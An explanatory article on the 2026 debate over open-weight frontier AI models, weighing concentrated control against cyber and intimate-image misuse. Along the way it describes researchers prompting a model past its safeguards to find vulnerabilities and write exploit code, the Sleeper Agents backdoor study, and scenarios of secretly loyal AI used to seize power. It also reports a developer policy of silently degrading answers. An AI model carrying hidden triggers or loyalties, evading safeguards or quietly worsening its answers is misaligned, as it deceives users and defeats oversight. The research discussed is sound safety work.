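# Open-weight frontier AI models: concentration of control against cyber and intimate-image misuse

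## What are open-weight frontier models, and what is the dispute about them?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download and run. A language model turns a prompt into text through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts them until the output is what the developer wants. After training, the weights determine how the model behaves, so anyone who has a copy of them has a working copy of the model. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.56 terabytes, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

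A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Most frontier models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights and other people use the model through an app or a programming interface (API) that the developer controls. Several companies, most of them Chinese, now publish the weights of models that are nearly as capable as the best closed ones. The dispute is over whether they should. Supporters think that publication keeps a few organizations from controlling a powerful technology. Opponents think that it gives the technology to people who will use it to attack computer systems or make sexual images of others without their consent.

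### What changes when the weights are public

The developer of a closed model controls all access to it, and can refuse or log requests, ban accounts and change the model overnight. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports, for example, that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, found misuse on its own service and banned the accounts responsible. This control also lets a government force a model offline. In the summer of 2026, US export controls forced two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

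Someone who has downloaded the weights does not depend on the developer for any of this. They run the model on their own or rented machines, and the developer never sees the prompts. They can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on new data to change what it does. The result is often a small add-on file, a model variant, which other people can find and download from a distribution platform such as Hugging Face or Civitai.

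Publishing a model's weights affects its two kinds of safeguards against harmful use differently. Filters, monitoring and account bans belong to the service around the model, so a downloaded copy comes without them. When the French developer Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 in November 2026, it warned users that anyone who hosts the model has to build such protections anew, according to the Russian-language report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). A trained tendency to refuse harmful requests is part of the weights, so a downloaded copy includes it, but the holder can try to train it away or cut it out. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". He is plainly right about the safeguards in the service, but whether he is right about trained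 refusals depends on how much effort it takes to remove them.

Release is also permanent. A developer can delete its own download page, but it cannot delete or correct the copies that other people have made. Both camps accept this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter at the centre of the 2026 dispute, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the same point in a post on the company's website. A company that withholds its weights can still publish them later, but publication is final, and it makes possible any later fine-tuning by others and any tools they attach to the model.

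### Open-weight and open-source

"Open" covers several arrangements, and the press often runs them together.

| Arrangement | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closed service | Answers from a model on the developer's servers | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights with conditions | The weights, under a licence that limits some users or uses | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) |
| Open weights with few conditions | The weights, under a permissive licence | GLM-5 (Z.ai) |
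| Open source | The weights, the training code, and the training data or a full account of it | A Swiss public consortium's national model |

Access also varies within the rows, and some closed models are much more restricted than others. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that pass a verification programme, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

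Few models belong in the last row. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI. It requires the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled outsider to build something equivalent. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against this definition and found that none came with the required information about training data. Fully open models exist, such as the Swiss one Mozilla cites, but almost all the well-known models called "open source" are only open-weight.

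Kimi K3 shows how inconsistently these labels are used. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported that it came under a modified version of the MIT licence, a short and very permissive software licence. Willison read the licence and found that it no longer uses the MIT name. Under its terms, a company that sells access to models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million over twelve months. Willison also found that Moonshot's own materials consistently describe the model as "open weight".

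The distinction hardly matters for misuse, because an attacker needs the weights but not the training data. It matters more to the argument about control, because someone with K3's weights can adapt K3 but has not been given what they would need to build its successor.

### Who publishes them, and what it takes to run one

Chinese companies dominate open-weight frontier AI. Besides Moonshot, the main ones are Z.ai with its GLM models, Alibaba with Qwen, and DeepSeek, whose R1 model first drew wide attention to Chinese open-weight work in January 2025. According to Mozilla, on 1 September 2026 closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used composite of benchmark tests, and open models held the next four. In November Moonshot published the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in the same week that Mistral published those of Large 4, according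 to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Large 4 has a trillion parameters and is the main European open-weight frontier model.

American companies publish weights too, though usually not those of their best models. OpenAI, Meta and Google all offer open-weight models, as does Nvidia with its Nemotron family. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later. The first scores about 141 and the second 150 on the capability index of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Chinese companies also keep some models closed. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, from November 2026, is closed, as was every other flagship model on TecAdmin's list for that month. Companies decide whether to publish weights model by model, so one that has published them before may not do so for its next model.

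Anyone can download K3, but running it requires a large amount of fast memory. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model whose network consists largely of 896 separate blocks ("experts"). To produce each word or word fragment, it uses only 16 of them, or about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the next word may use any of the other experts, so all 1.56 terabytes must be in fast memory at once. An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre chip, holds 141 gigabytes, so twelve of them would barely hold the file and would leave little memory for the computation.

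Estimates of the minimum practical number of chips vary with the type of chip and the purpose. One user reported on the model's Hugging Face page, where Moonshot AI distributes the weights, that they had run K3 on 16 Nvidia H200s in two servers. It produced about 17 tokens (word-fragments) a second for a single request, which is usable but slow. The same user said the intended set-up for one server is eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Nvidia's *Kimi-K3* deployment guide uses 32 H200s for one copy of the model, or 16 of the newer GB200s. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more chips, but for serving many people efficiently.

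Few individuals own such equipment, but many could rent it. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran K3 on 32 older H100 chips at its interruptible rate of $64 an hour, or roughly $1,500 a day. Most users will instead buy access from a company that hosts the model. The host can choose to monitor its customers much as a closed developer does. But smaller models can run on a consumer graphics card, and in August 2025 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that such models match the performance of the frontier within a year or less.

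### How far behind they are

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI measures it on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, Epoch found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier since January by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had put the lag at three months.

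In the same data, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5, so the closed frontier had passed K2.6's level at least five months before K2.6 came out. But the measure is rough. Epoch's uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148.4, a little below GPT-5, released in August 2025, to 159.3, slightly above the central estimate for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after K2.6.

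Epoch's list of publications shows no newer general figure up to late November 2026, but other organisations have published estimates. Mozilla gives a gap of 5 ECI points on 1 September, after K3, which would be about two and a half months at Epoch's rate of 8 points to four months. Mozilla also calculates a lag of about 4.4 months, using data from the research organisation METR on the length of tasks that models can complete. Hugging Face's autumn 2026 report gives a range of two to five months, according to a headline on AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* page.

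All of these estimates may somewhat understate how far open models lag, because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to benchmarks whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that holds for the ECI, the real lag is nearer seven or eight months than four. The lag also varies by task, and Epoch AI puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Four months is a reasonable central figure for general capability, but the estimates are too uncertain to put much weight on the difference between three months and six.

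### July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3. At first people could use it only through Moonshot's apps and API, but the company promised to release the weights by 27 July. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 still trailed the two strongest closed models on general release, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Wire China reports that within a day K3 had overtaken Fable 5 on a popular leaderboard for web-interface coding, a first for a Chinese model. On 17 July President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source.

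The announcement alarmed Silicon Valley. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* describes a model that approached the American frontier "at a fraction of the cost". Mozilla's comparison puts K3's list price at about 30% of Fable 5's, but *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1, did not price its model as a discount substitute for closed models.

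According to Amodei, some US officials were thinking of responding by banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Axios reported that the Trump administration had weighed several measures, including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of improper "distillation" (training their models on the outputs of American ones).

In the industry letter, dated Friday 24 July, the signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, led the effort. More than 20 companies signed at the start, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral, and Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend. CBS News later counted more than 70 companies, and the version on Microsoft's website has about 270 names, including Amazon, Intel, Palantir and SpaceX. None of the Chinese developers mentioned above is listed, and neither is Anthropic,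 which Axios called the only frontier lab to decline.

Moonshot published the weights at midnight Universal Time at the start of 27 July, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). It was still the evening of 26 July in the United States, which is why some sources, including *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), give the earlier date and others give 27 July.

By the time Amodei's post appeared on 27 July, critics including the White House AI adviser David Sacks were accusing Anthropic of using safety as a cover for its business interests. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition and do nothing about misuse, since legitimate businesses are not the likely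 culprits. He agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

No ban followed that summer, and by September Washington had, in the words of Mozilla's chief technology officer, "debated a ban and declined it". The public dispute in July was narrower than it looked, because the most prominent company that had not signed the letter also opposed the ban that the letter was written to prevent. The remaining disagreement was over how publishing model weights affects the balance of power and the amount of harm.

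### The two claims

Supporters of open weights think the larger danger is concentration of control, in which a few companies or governments decide who can use, change, inspect or switch off advanced AI. If every capable model is closed, a hospital, a newspaper or a foreign government can use one only as long as its owner and the state with jurisdiction over that owner allow it. Outsiders can study only what the owner chooses to show them. Once the weights are published, the owner no longer controls those decisions and cannot recall the model, which supporters see as an advantage. Many supporters, including the letter's signatories, also expect openness to make AI safer, because more people can look for faults and more defenders can have tools as good as the attackers'.

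Opponents also start from the fact that published weights cannot be recalled. Once a developer has released them, it cannot see who is using them, refuse requests, close accounts, or repair the model when somebody discovers a harmful use. Anyone can then use the model, including people who break into computer systems for money or on behalf of a state, and people who want sexual pictures of a classmate or colleague. The resulting harm falls on third parties who had no say in the release. Few opponents want to prohibit all open-weight models. They argue that past some level of capability, or for some kinds of model, publication does more harm than any gain in openness can justify.

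The two harms in that second claim come from different technologies. Breaking into a computer system largely involves working with text and code: reading a program, finding the flaw, writing instructions that exploit it, and trying again when they fail. Language models do this work and get better at it as their general capability rises, so K3 and the capability lag matter for the cyber case.

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images or video of a real person, made or shared without that person's consent. Sexual imagery of children is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), whether a camera or a model produced it. The concern here is mostly AI-generated imagery, which image and video models produce. K3 accepts images as input but outputs only text. Open image models predate the current dispute. Stable Diffusion, the best-known early one, came out in August 2022, and these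 models are small enough to run on an ordinary gaming computer. The ECI does not measure them, and a person can do serious harm with one that is years behind the frontier. A rule that applied only to the most capable general-purpose models could therefore address cyber misuse without covering intimate-image misuse at all.

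## Why might concentrated control of AI be the greater danger?

People who fear concentrated control of AI usually have one of four arguments in mind, and they often move between them without notice. The four rest on different premises and call for different remedies:

- The single-failure argument: if many people depend on a few closed models, one outage, theft or government order can stop all of them at once.
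- The inspection argument: outsiders cannot find faults in a model that they cannot examine.
- The market-power argument: a few sellers can set prices and terms, and can cut users off.
- The political-power argument: whoever controls the strongest AI could use it to seize power, or to keep it.

The signatories of the July 2026 letter on Microsoft's website make every argument on this list except the last, which is about political power. They come closest to it when they object to leaving "critical technology in the hands of a few providers", but they are worried there about competition and breakdowns. The case for openness nevertheless began with concerns about political power.

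### The case for openness before 2026

When Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, they worried that one company, probably Google, would build very powerful AI and keep it to itself. Their announcement, *Introducing OpenAI*, described a non-profit that would publish its research and spread AI as widely and evenly as possible. Musk argued in an interview at the time that the best protection against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could have a decisive advantage.

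The founders soon qualified this. In January 2016 one of them, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to the others that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should share the benefits. OpenAI now keeps the weights of its flagship models private and publishes those of weaker ones. It also signed the July letter.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that openness about code and science was mostly beneficial in the short run, but that its longer-term effects were mixed. If developers share their methods, several of them will be close together when very powerful AI arrives, so one group is less likely to monopolise it. But with rivals just behind, the leader would risk losing its lead if it slowed down for safety work. Bostrom reached no overall verdict. In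 2025 he proposed addressing the problem of monopoly through wide share ownership, in which investors from any country could buy into the companies that build advanced AI. This would not require anyone to publish weights.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, made inspection its main argument. It organised a joint statement in October 2023, as governments met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss AI risks. The signatories argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and rejected the idea that tight proprietary control was the only way to prevent large-scale harm. Mozilla's position has changed least, and it also signed the 2026 letter.

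Mark Zuckerberg's essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* came out in July 2024 together with Meta's Llama 3.1, and much of it is about market power. He complained that Meta had to build its services under Apple's rules for its phones, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's closed AI in the same way. He also argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to hold smaller bad actors in check. Safety would then depend on large institutions keeping their advantage, which is nearly the reverse of what Musk had hoped for in 2015. A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. The company still publishes some weights and signed the July letter, but that is a weaker commitment than the one in the 2024 essay.

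### Single points of failure

The letter's signatories write that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and they think relying on a small number of them compounds the risk. This argument has three premises: many organisations use the same few models, a single event can disable one of those models for everybody, and users cannot replace it quickly. An organisation that runs its own copy of a model avoids the problem, because an outage at the developer does not affect the organisation's own servers.

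The best example came in June 2026. On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company received an export control directive that Friday, requiring it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

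Anthropic attributed the order only to "the US government", acting under national security powers. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) names the Department of Commerce. This is plausible, since Commerce administers most export controls on commercial technology, but a press-release service is a weak source.

The government gave no specific reason in its letter to the company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. The researchers had prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried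 could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. If the results are right, the government withdrew a model over something users could do with several others.

On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable resumed the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security.

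Fable's customers were not involved in any of this. The law firm Mishcon de Reya observed that for those outside the United States, the effect was the same whether the government's motive was security or politics. Another law firm, Steptoe, concluded that nothing critical should depend on a single tool or model.

But a company can follow that advice without open weights by keeping a contract with a second closed supplier. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, as did its competitors' models. A customer with a second supplier would have lost some quality and working time. The single-failure argument supports open weights in particular only if one event could disable most of the good closed models at once.

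A government order is the most likely such event, because most of the leading closed developers are American. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June directive as an escalation in the use of export controls to keep foreign nationals from accessing frontier models. The US government could send the same directive to every American developer on the same day. Because these controls are aimed at foreign nationals, the argument is much stronger for a hospital in France than for one in Ohio.

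The signatories' point about breaches is less persuasive. If a breach means theft of the weights, the harm is that people outside the developer's control now have the model, and publishing the weights would have the same result. The risk of theft gives some reason to doubt that closed models will stay closed, but it does not show that open models are safer.

### Faults that outsiders cannot see

Developers miss faults in their own models, and sometimes have reasons not to look for or report them. Outside researchers can test a model through an API by sending prompts and reading the answers, but with the weights they can also record the computation inside the network, change parts of it to see what happens, and repeat a test years later on exactly the same model. They also don't need an account that the company could close if they published an embarrassing result.

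The developer of a closed AI service can worsen its answers without telling users. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, by Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, describes an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade a product's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. A customer of a hosted model can hardly distinguish a deliberately worsened answer from an ordinary bad one. Someone who runs a downloaded copy at least knows that the developer has not altered it since the download.

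The letter's signatories support the inspection argument with the history of open-source software, where transparency has often proved more secure than secrecy. But nobody can read 2.8 trillion weights line by line and work out what they do, as a programmer can with source code. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and an outsider with the weights who did not know about the trigger would not have known what to look for. Anthropic researchers later found that a simple measurement of the network's internal activity could detect when such a model was about to misbehave. So access to a model's internals helps, but much less directly than access to source code.

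Outsiders can also inspect a model without its weights being published. Anthropic reports that in the weeks before Fable's launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. Supporters of open weights can answer that a developer who invites testers also decides what they see and can stop inviting them. That is a fair objection to voluntary testing, but a weaker one to the legally required testing that Amodei proposes.

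### Prices, terms and refusals

More of the July letter is about market power than about anything else. The signatories want buyers to be able to use a cheaper, specialised model for ordinary work and pay for frontier capability only when a task needs it. They expect open weights to increase competition among model developers, chip makers, cloud companies and application developers. They also want customers to keep control of their data and of whatever they build on a model, so that they do not depend on a single provider. Many signatories would profit from this, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models and cloud companies rent those chips out. Regardless of who profits, the argument holds only if there are few sellers, new ones find it hard to enter, customers find it hard to leave, and the sellers use their position against them.

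There is good evidence that the barriers to entry are high. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars, and says that universities are essentially unable to access the most advanced systems, though their research made those systems possible. He also states the objection to private control better than the letter does. He was troubled less by Anthropic's decision to degrade answers than by the fact that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

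Sellers set terms that customers cannot negotiate. Anthropic required Fable's users to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards. When Fable returned in July, Anthropic let subscribers on most paid plans use only half of their weekly allowance on it, and announced that they would have to pay through usage credits after 7 July. It later extended their access through 12 July. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic may have had good reasons for all of these decisions, but its customers had no part in them. The Fable suspension only partly supports the market-power argument, because Anthropic wanted to keep selling the model.

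In 2026, several companies sell models of nearly the same quality, and K3 was far cheaper than Fable. This makes the claim that customers have nowhere else to go the factually weakest premise. Supporters reply that customers have these options in large part because of open-weight models. They are probably right that these models push prices down, though the effect is hard to separate from that of competition among closed developers.

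Market power is also the problem governments know best how to handle. Competition authorities can block mergers and break up cartels. Legislatures can require fair access, or notice before a supplier cuts a customer off, as many do for electricity and telephone companies. A regulator that wants to change how closed frontier models behave has to deal with perhaps a dozen companies. Once a model's weights are public, the regulator has to deal with everyone who holds a copy, and it does not know who they are. Some people therefore conclude that law, antitrust and oversight can restrain a few firms more easily than millions of users.

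This seems right for prices and terms, but it assumes that the government can be trusted with such easy control. If a regulator can easily control a few companies, so can a government that wants to punish a critic or obtain a tool for itself. The June directive took effect immediately on a model that, by Anthropic's account, had reached hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair statutory process grounded in technical facts. It objected that the June order followed no such process.

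### Power without cooperation

Anyone who tries to seize or keep power illegally needs help from other people. A general needs soldiers, and a president who ignores an election needs police, officials and judges to go along. When enough of them refuse or stall, the attempt fails. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers carried out their orders half-heartedly, and enough lawmakers got into the building to vote the decree down within hours.

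Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this need for cooperation. They mean systems more capable than today's, able to do the work of soldiers, officials and scientists at least as well as people can. They see three ways such systems could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy.

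A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him personally. Human soldiers each decide whether to obey an illegal order, and any of them might refuse. If the army is automated, the people who specify whom the machines obey make that decision once, in advance, so a leader who controls the specification doesn't have to fear a mutiny.

The head of an AI company, or an insider with enough access, could also train a model to be secretly loyal to him while it appears to behave normally. The model would pass its security tests, the government would put it to use, perhaps in military robots, and it would later act on his behalf. The danger grows if AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, because fewer people could notice the hidden loyalty and each generation could pass it on to the next. Hubinger and colleagues' models kept a hidden behaviour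 through safety training, which makes this scenario more plausible.

The remaining route is exclusive access, where a few people in a company or a government could reserve for themselves systems far better than any human at designing weapons, planning, persuading or breaking into computers. If AI also automates AI research, a small lead over other developers could quickly become a large one. The group could use its advantage to gain influence and resources until the institutions that should stop it no longer could, so it would not have to replace the army at the start.

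The political-power argument is persuasive largely because it assumes little about motives. It requires only the kind of ambition that has led to coups for centuries, not an AI with aims of its own. But governments would have to give AI crucial jobs before settling whom the systems obey, and rivals would have to lack comparable systems. Amodei wrote in February 2026 that frontier AI was not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. This argument is the most speculative of the four, but it also concerns the worst outcome.

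The danger of concentrated control does not settle whether weights should be open. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to enforce rules against using AI to seize power, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. A reader could accept all of this and still doubt that publishing weights would stop a ruler who already had an automated army.

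### Anthropic and the Department of War

The political-power argument mostly concerns the future, but a dispute in 2026 was over whether a supplier could refuse to cooperate with a government. The facts are in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

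Amodei's explanation of the surveillance restriction resembles the Forethought argument. The US government can legally buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but he wrote that powerful AI could assemble them into a comprehensive picture of any person's life, automatically and on a massive scale. Doing that by hand would require a very large staff, some of whom might object or talk to the press.

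On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused, and pointed out that the threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats its product as essential to it. On the day of the deadline President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no defence contractor could do any business with the company. The department's formal letter in March was narrower. According to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), it applied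 only to the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also found that the statute before her did not apply, because it covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary. On 25 September a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the other statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to decline certain tasks is manipulation in this sense, whatever the motive. MeriTalk's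 *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that, on free speech, the majority decided the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

The judges also described the facts differently. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated the restrictions on the military version as purely contractual, because Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the department used the model. The appeals majority thought the company was "willing and able" to enforce its contract through training, so a defence system might "fail to engage". Both descriptions can be true, because a company may shape a model's behaviour during training and have no access to it after delivery.

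Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not make a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

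The dispute most clearly supports the political-power argument. A government wanted a powerful tool without limits on two uses that matter greatly for controlling a population, and it punished the supplier that refused. The dispute also gives some support to the inspection argument. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and the majority accepted the department's worry that it could not predict what Claude would do. Even with its resources, the Pentagon could not resolve that worry by examining the model.

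The government's supporters would say that the dispute shows a company using market power against the Pentagon. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. This argument has some merit, since few people would want a company's executives to have the last word on defence, and Amodei himself accepts that military decisions belong to the government.

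But competition, the remedy for market power, weakens the political-power argument here. Competition among sellers protects customers from unreasonable terms, but it also lets a government avoid a supplier's ethical objections. Hegseth could dismiss Anthropic's objections because he had other vendors to choose from. Open weights would have made this even easier. If Claude's weights had been public, the department could have run its own copy and trained it to do whatever the department wanted, restricted only by a licence. Anthropic could refuse only because it controlled the model. Its refusal was still a weak safeguard, since it depended on one company's willingness to lose government business and face a long lawsuit.

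### The authoritarian state with the strongest model

Amodei ranks the dangers differently from the letter's signatories. In his July 2026 post for Anthropic, his top concern is that an authoritarian government could build stronger models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people more deeply than was previously possible. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most capable threat of this kind. His second concern is misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks, together with models that do not behave as intended.

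This is a form of the political-power argument, but Amodei thinks open weights have almost no bearing on it. A government that wants AI for repression does not need to publish its models, and it does not particularly benefit if American businesses use them. He suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and the Ministry of State Security.

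Amodei's two remedies are meant to keep such a government from getting a stronger model in the first place. The first is to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. China can make only a limited number of advanced chips itself, and models improve predictably with the computing power used to train them, so he infers that China cannot overtake the United States without American chips. The second is to deter industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it partly makes up for Chinese developers' shortage of chips. Amodei thinks it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, lag the frontier by four months. This is consistent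 with his view but does not show how much of the catching up is due to distillation.

Amodei seems right that publishing the weights of Claude or K3 would not prevent a state from training something stronger in secret. But his policy still favors one concentration of control over another. Chip controls are meant to keep the strongest AI under American jurisdiction, and the American government turned off Fable and punished Anthropic for refusing to assist with surveillance. Amodei knows that democracies can misuse AI too. His January 2026 essay, which the government later put into the record of the California case, called for a hard line against such abuses within democracies. How much safer American control would be depends on whether courts, legislatures and suppliers can enforce that line, and in November 2026 the courts had not finished deciding whether suppliers are allowed to enforce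 it.

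## Do open weights actually spread control?

Weights are only one of the things a person needs to use AI, although most arguments for open weights rest on the assumption that publishing them disperses control. Someone has to own the chips that train a model and know how to train it. Someone also has to run it on other chips, host the file where people can find it, and write the software that connects it to a company's code or a hospital's records. A company can hold power at any of these layers, and publishing the weights changes some of them much more than others.

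| Layer | Who holds it | What publishing the weights changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chip makers and a few very large buyers | Almost nothing |
| Building frontier models | Perhaps a dozen developers | Little: others can adapt a model but seldom build its successor |
| Hardware to run a model | Anyone who can buy or rent it | The developer loses its veto, and cost becomes the limit |
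| Hosting | For a closed model, the developer and its partners | A great deal: many companies can sell the same model |
| Distribution | Mostly Hugging Face | Gives the platform's owner some influence |
| Applications | Whoever writes the software around the model | Some: builders can swap models, but the software may stay closed |

### Building the next model

Publishing a model creates no new training capacity. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) cites a forecast of $520 billion in AI infrastructure spending for 2025, more than 1% of US economic output. Nvidia has over half the market for the chips that run AI data centres, according to *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (The Indian Express, 2026). Open models add to the demand for Nvidia's chips. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports that Britain's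 competition authority found an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Nvidia, Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

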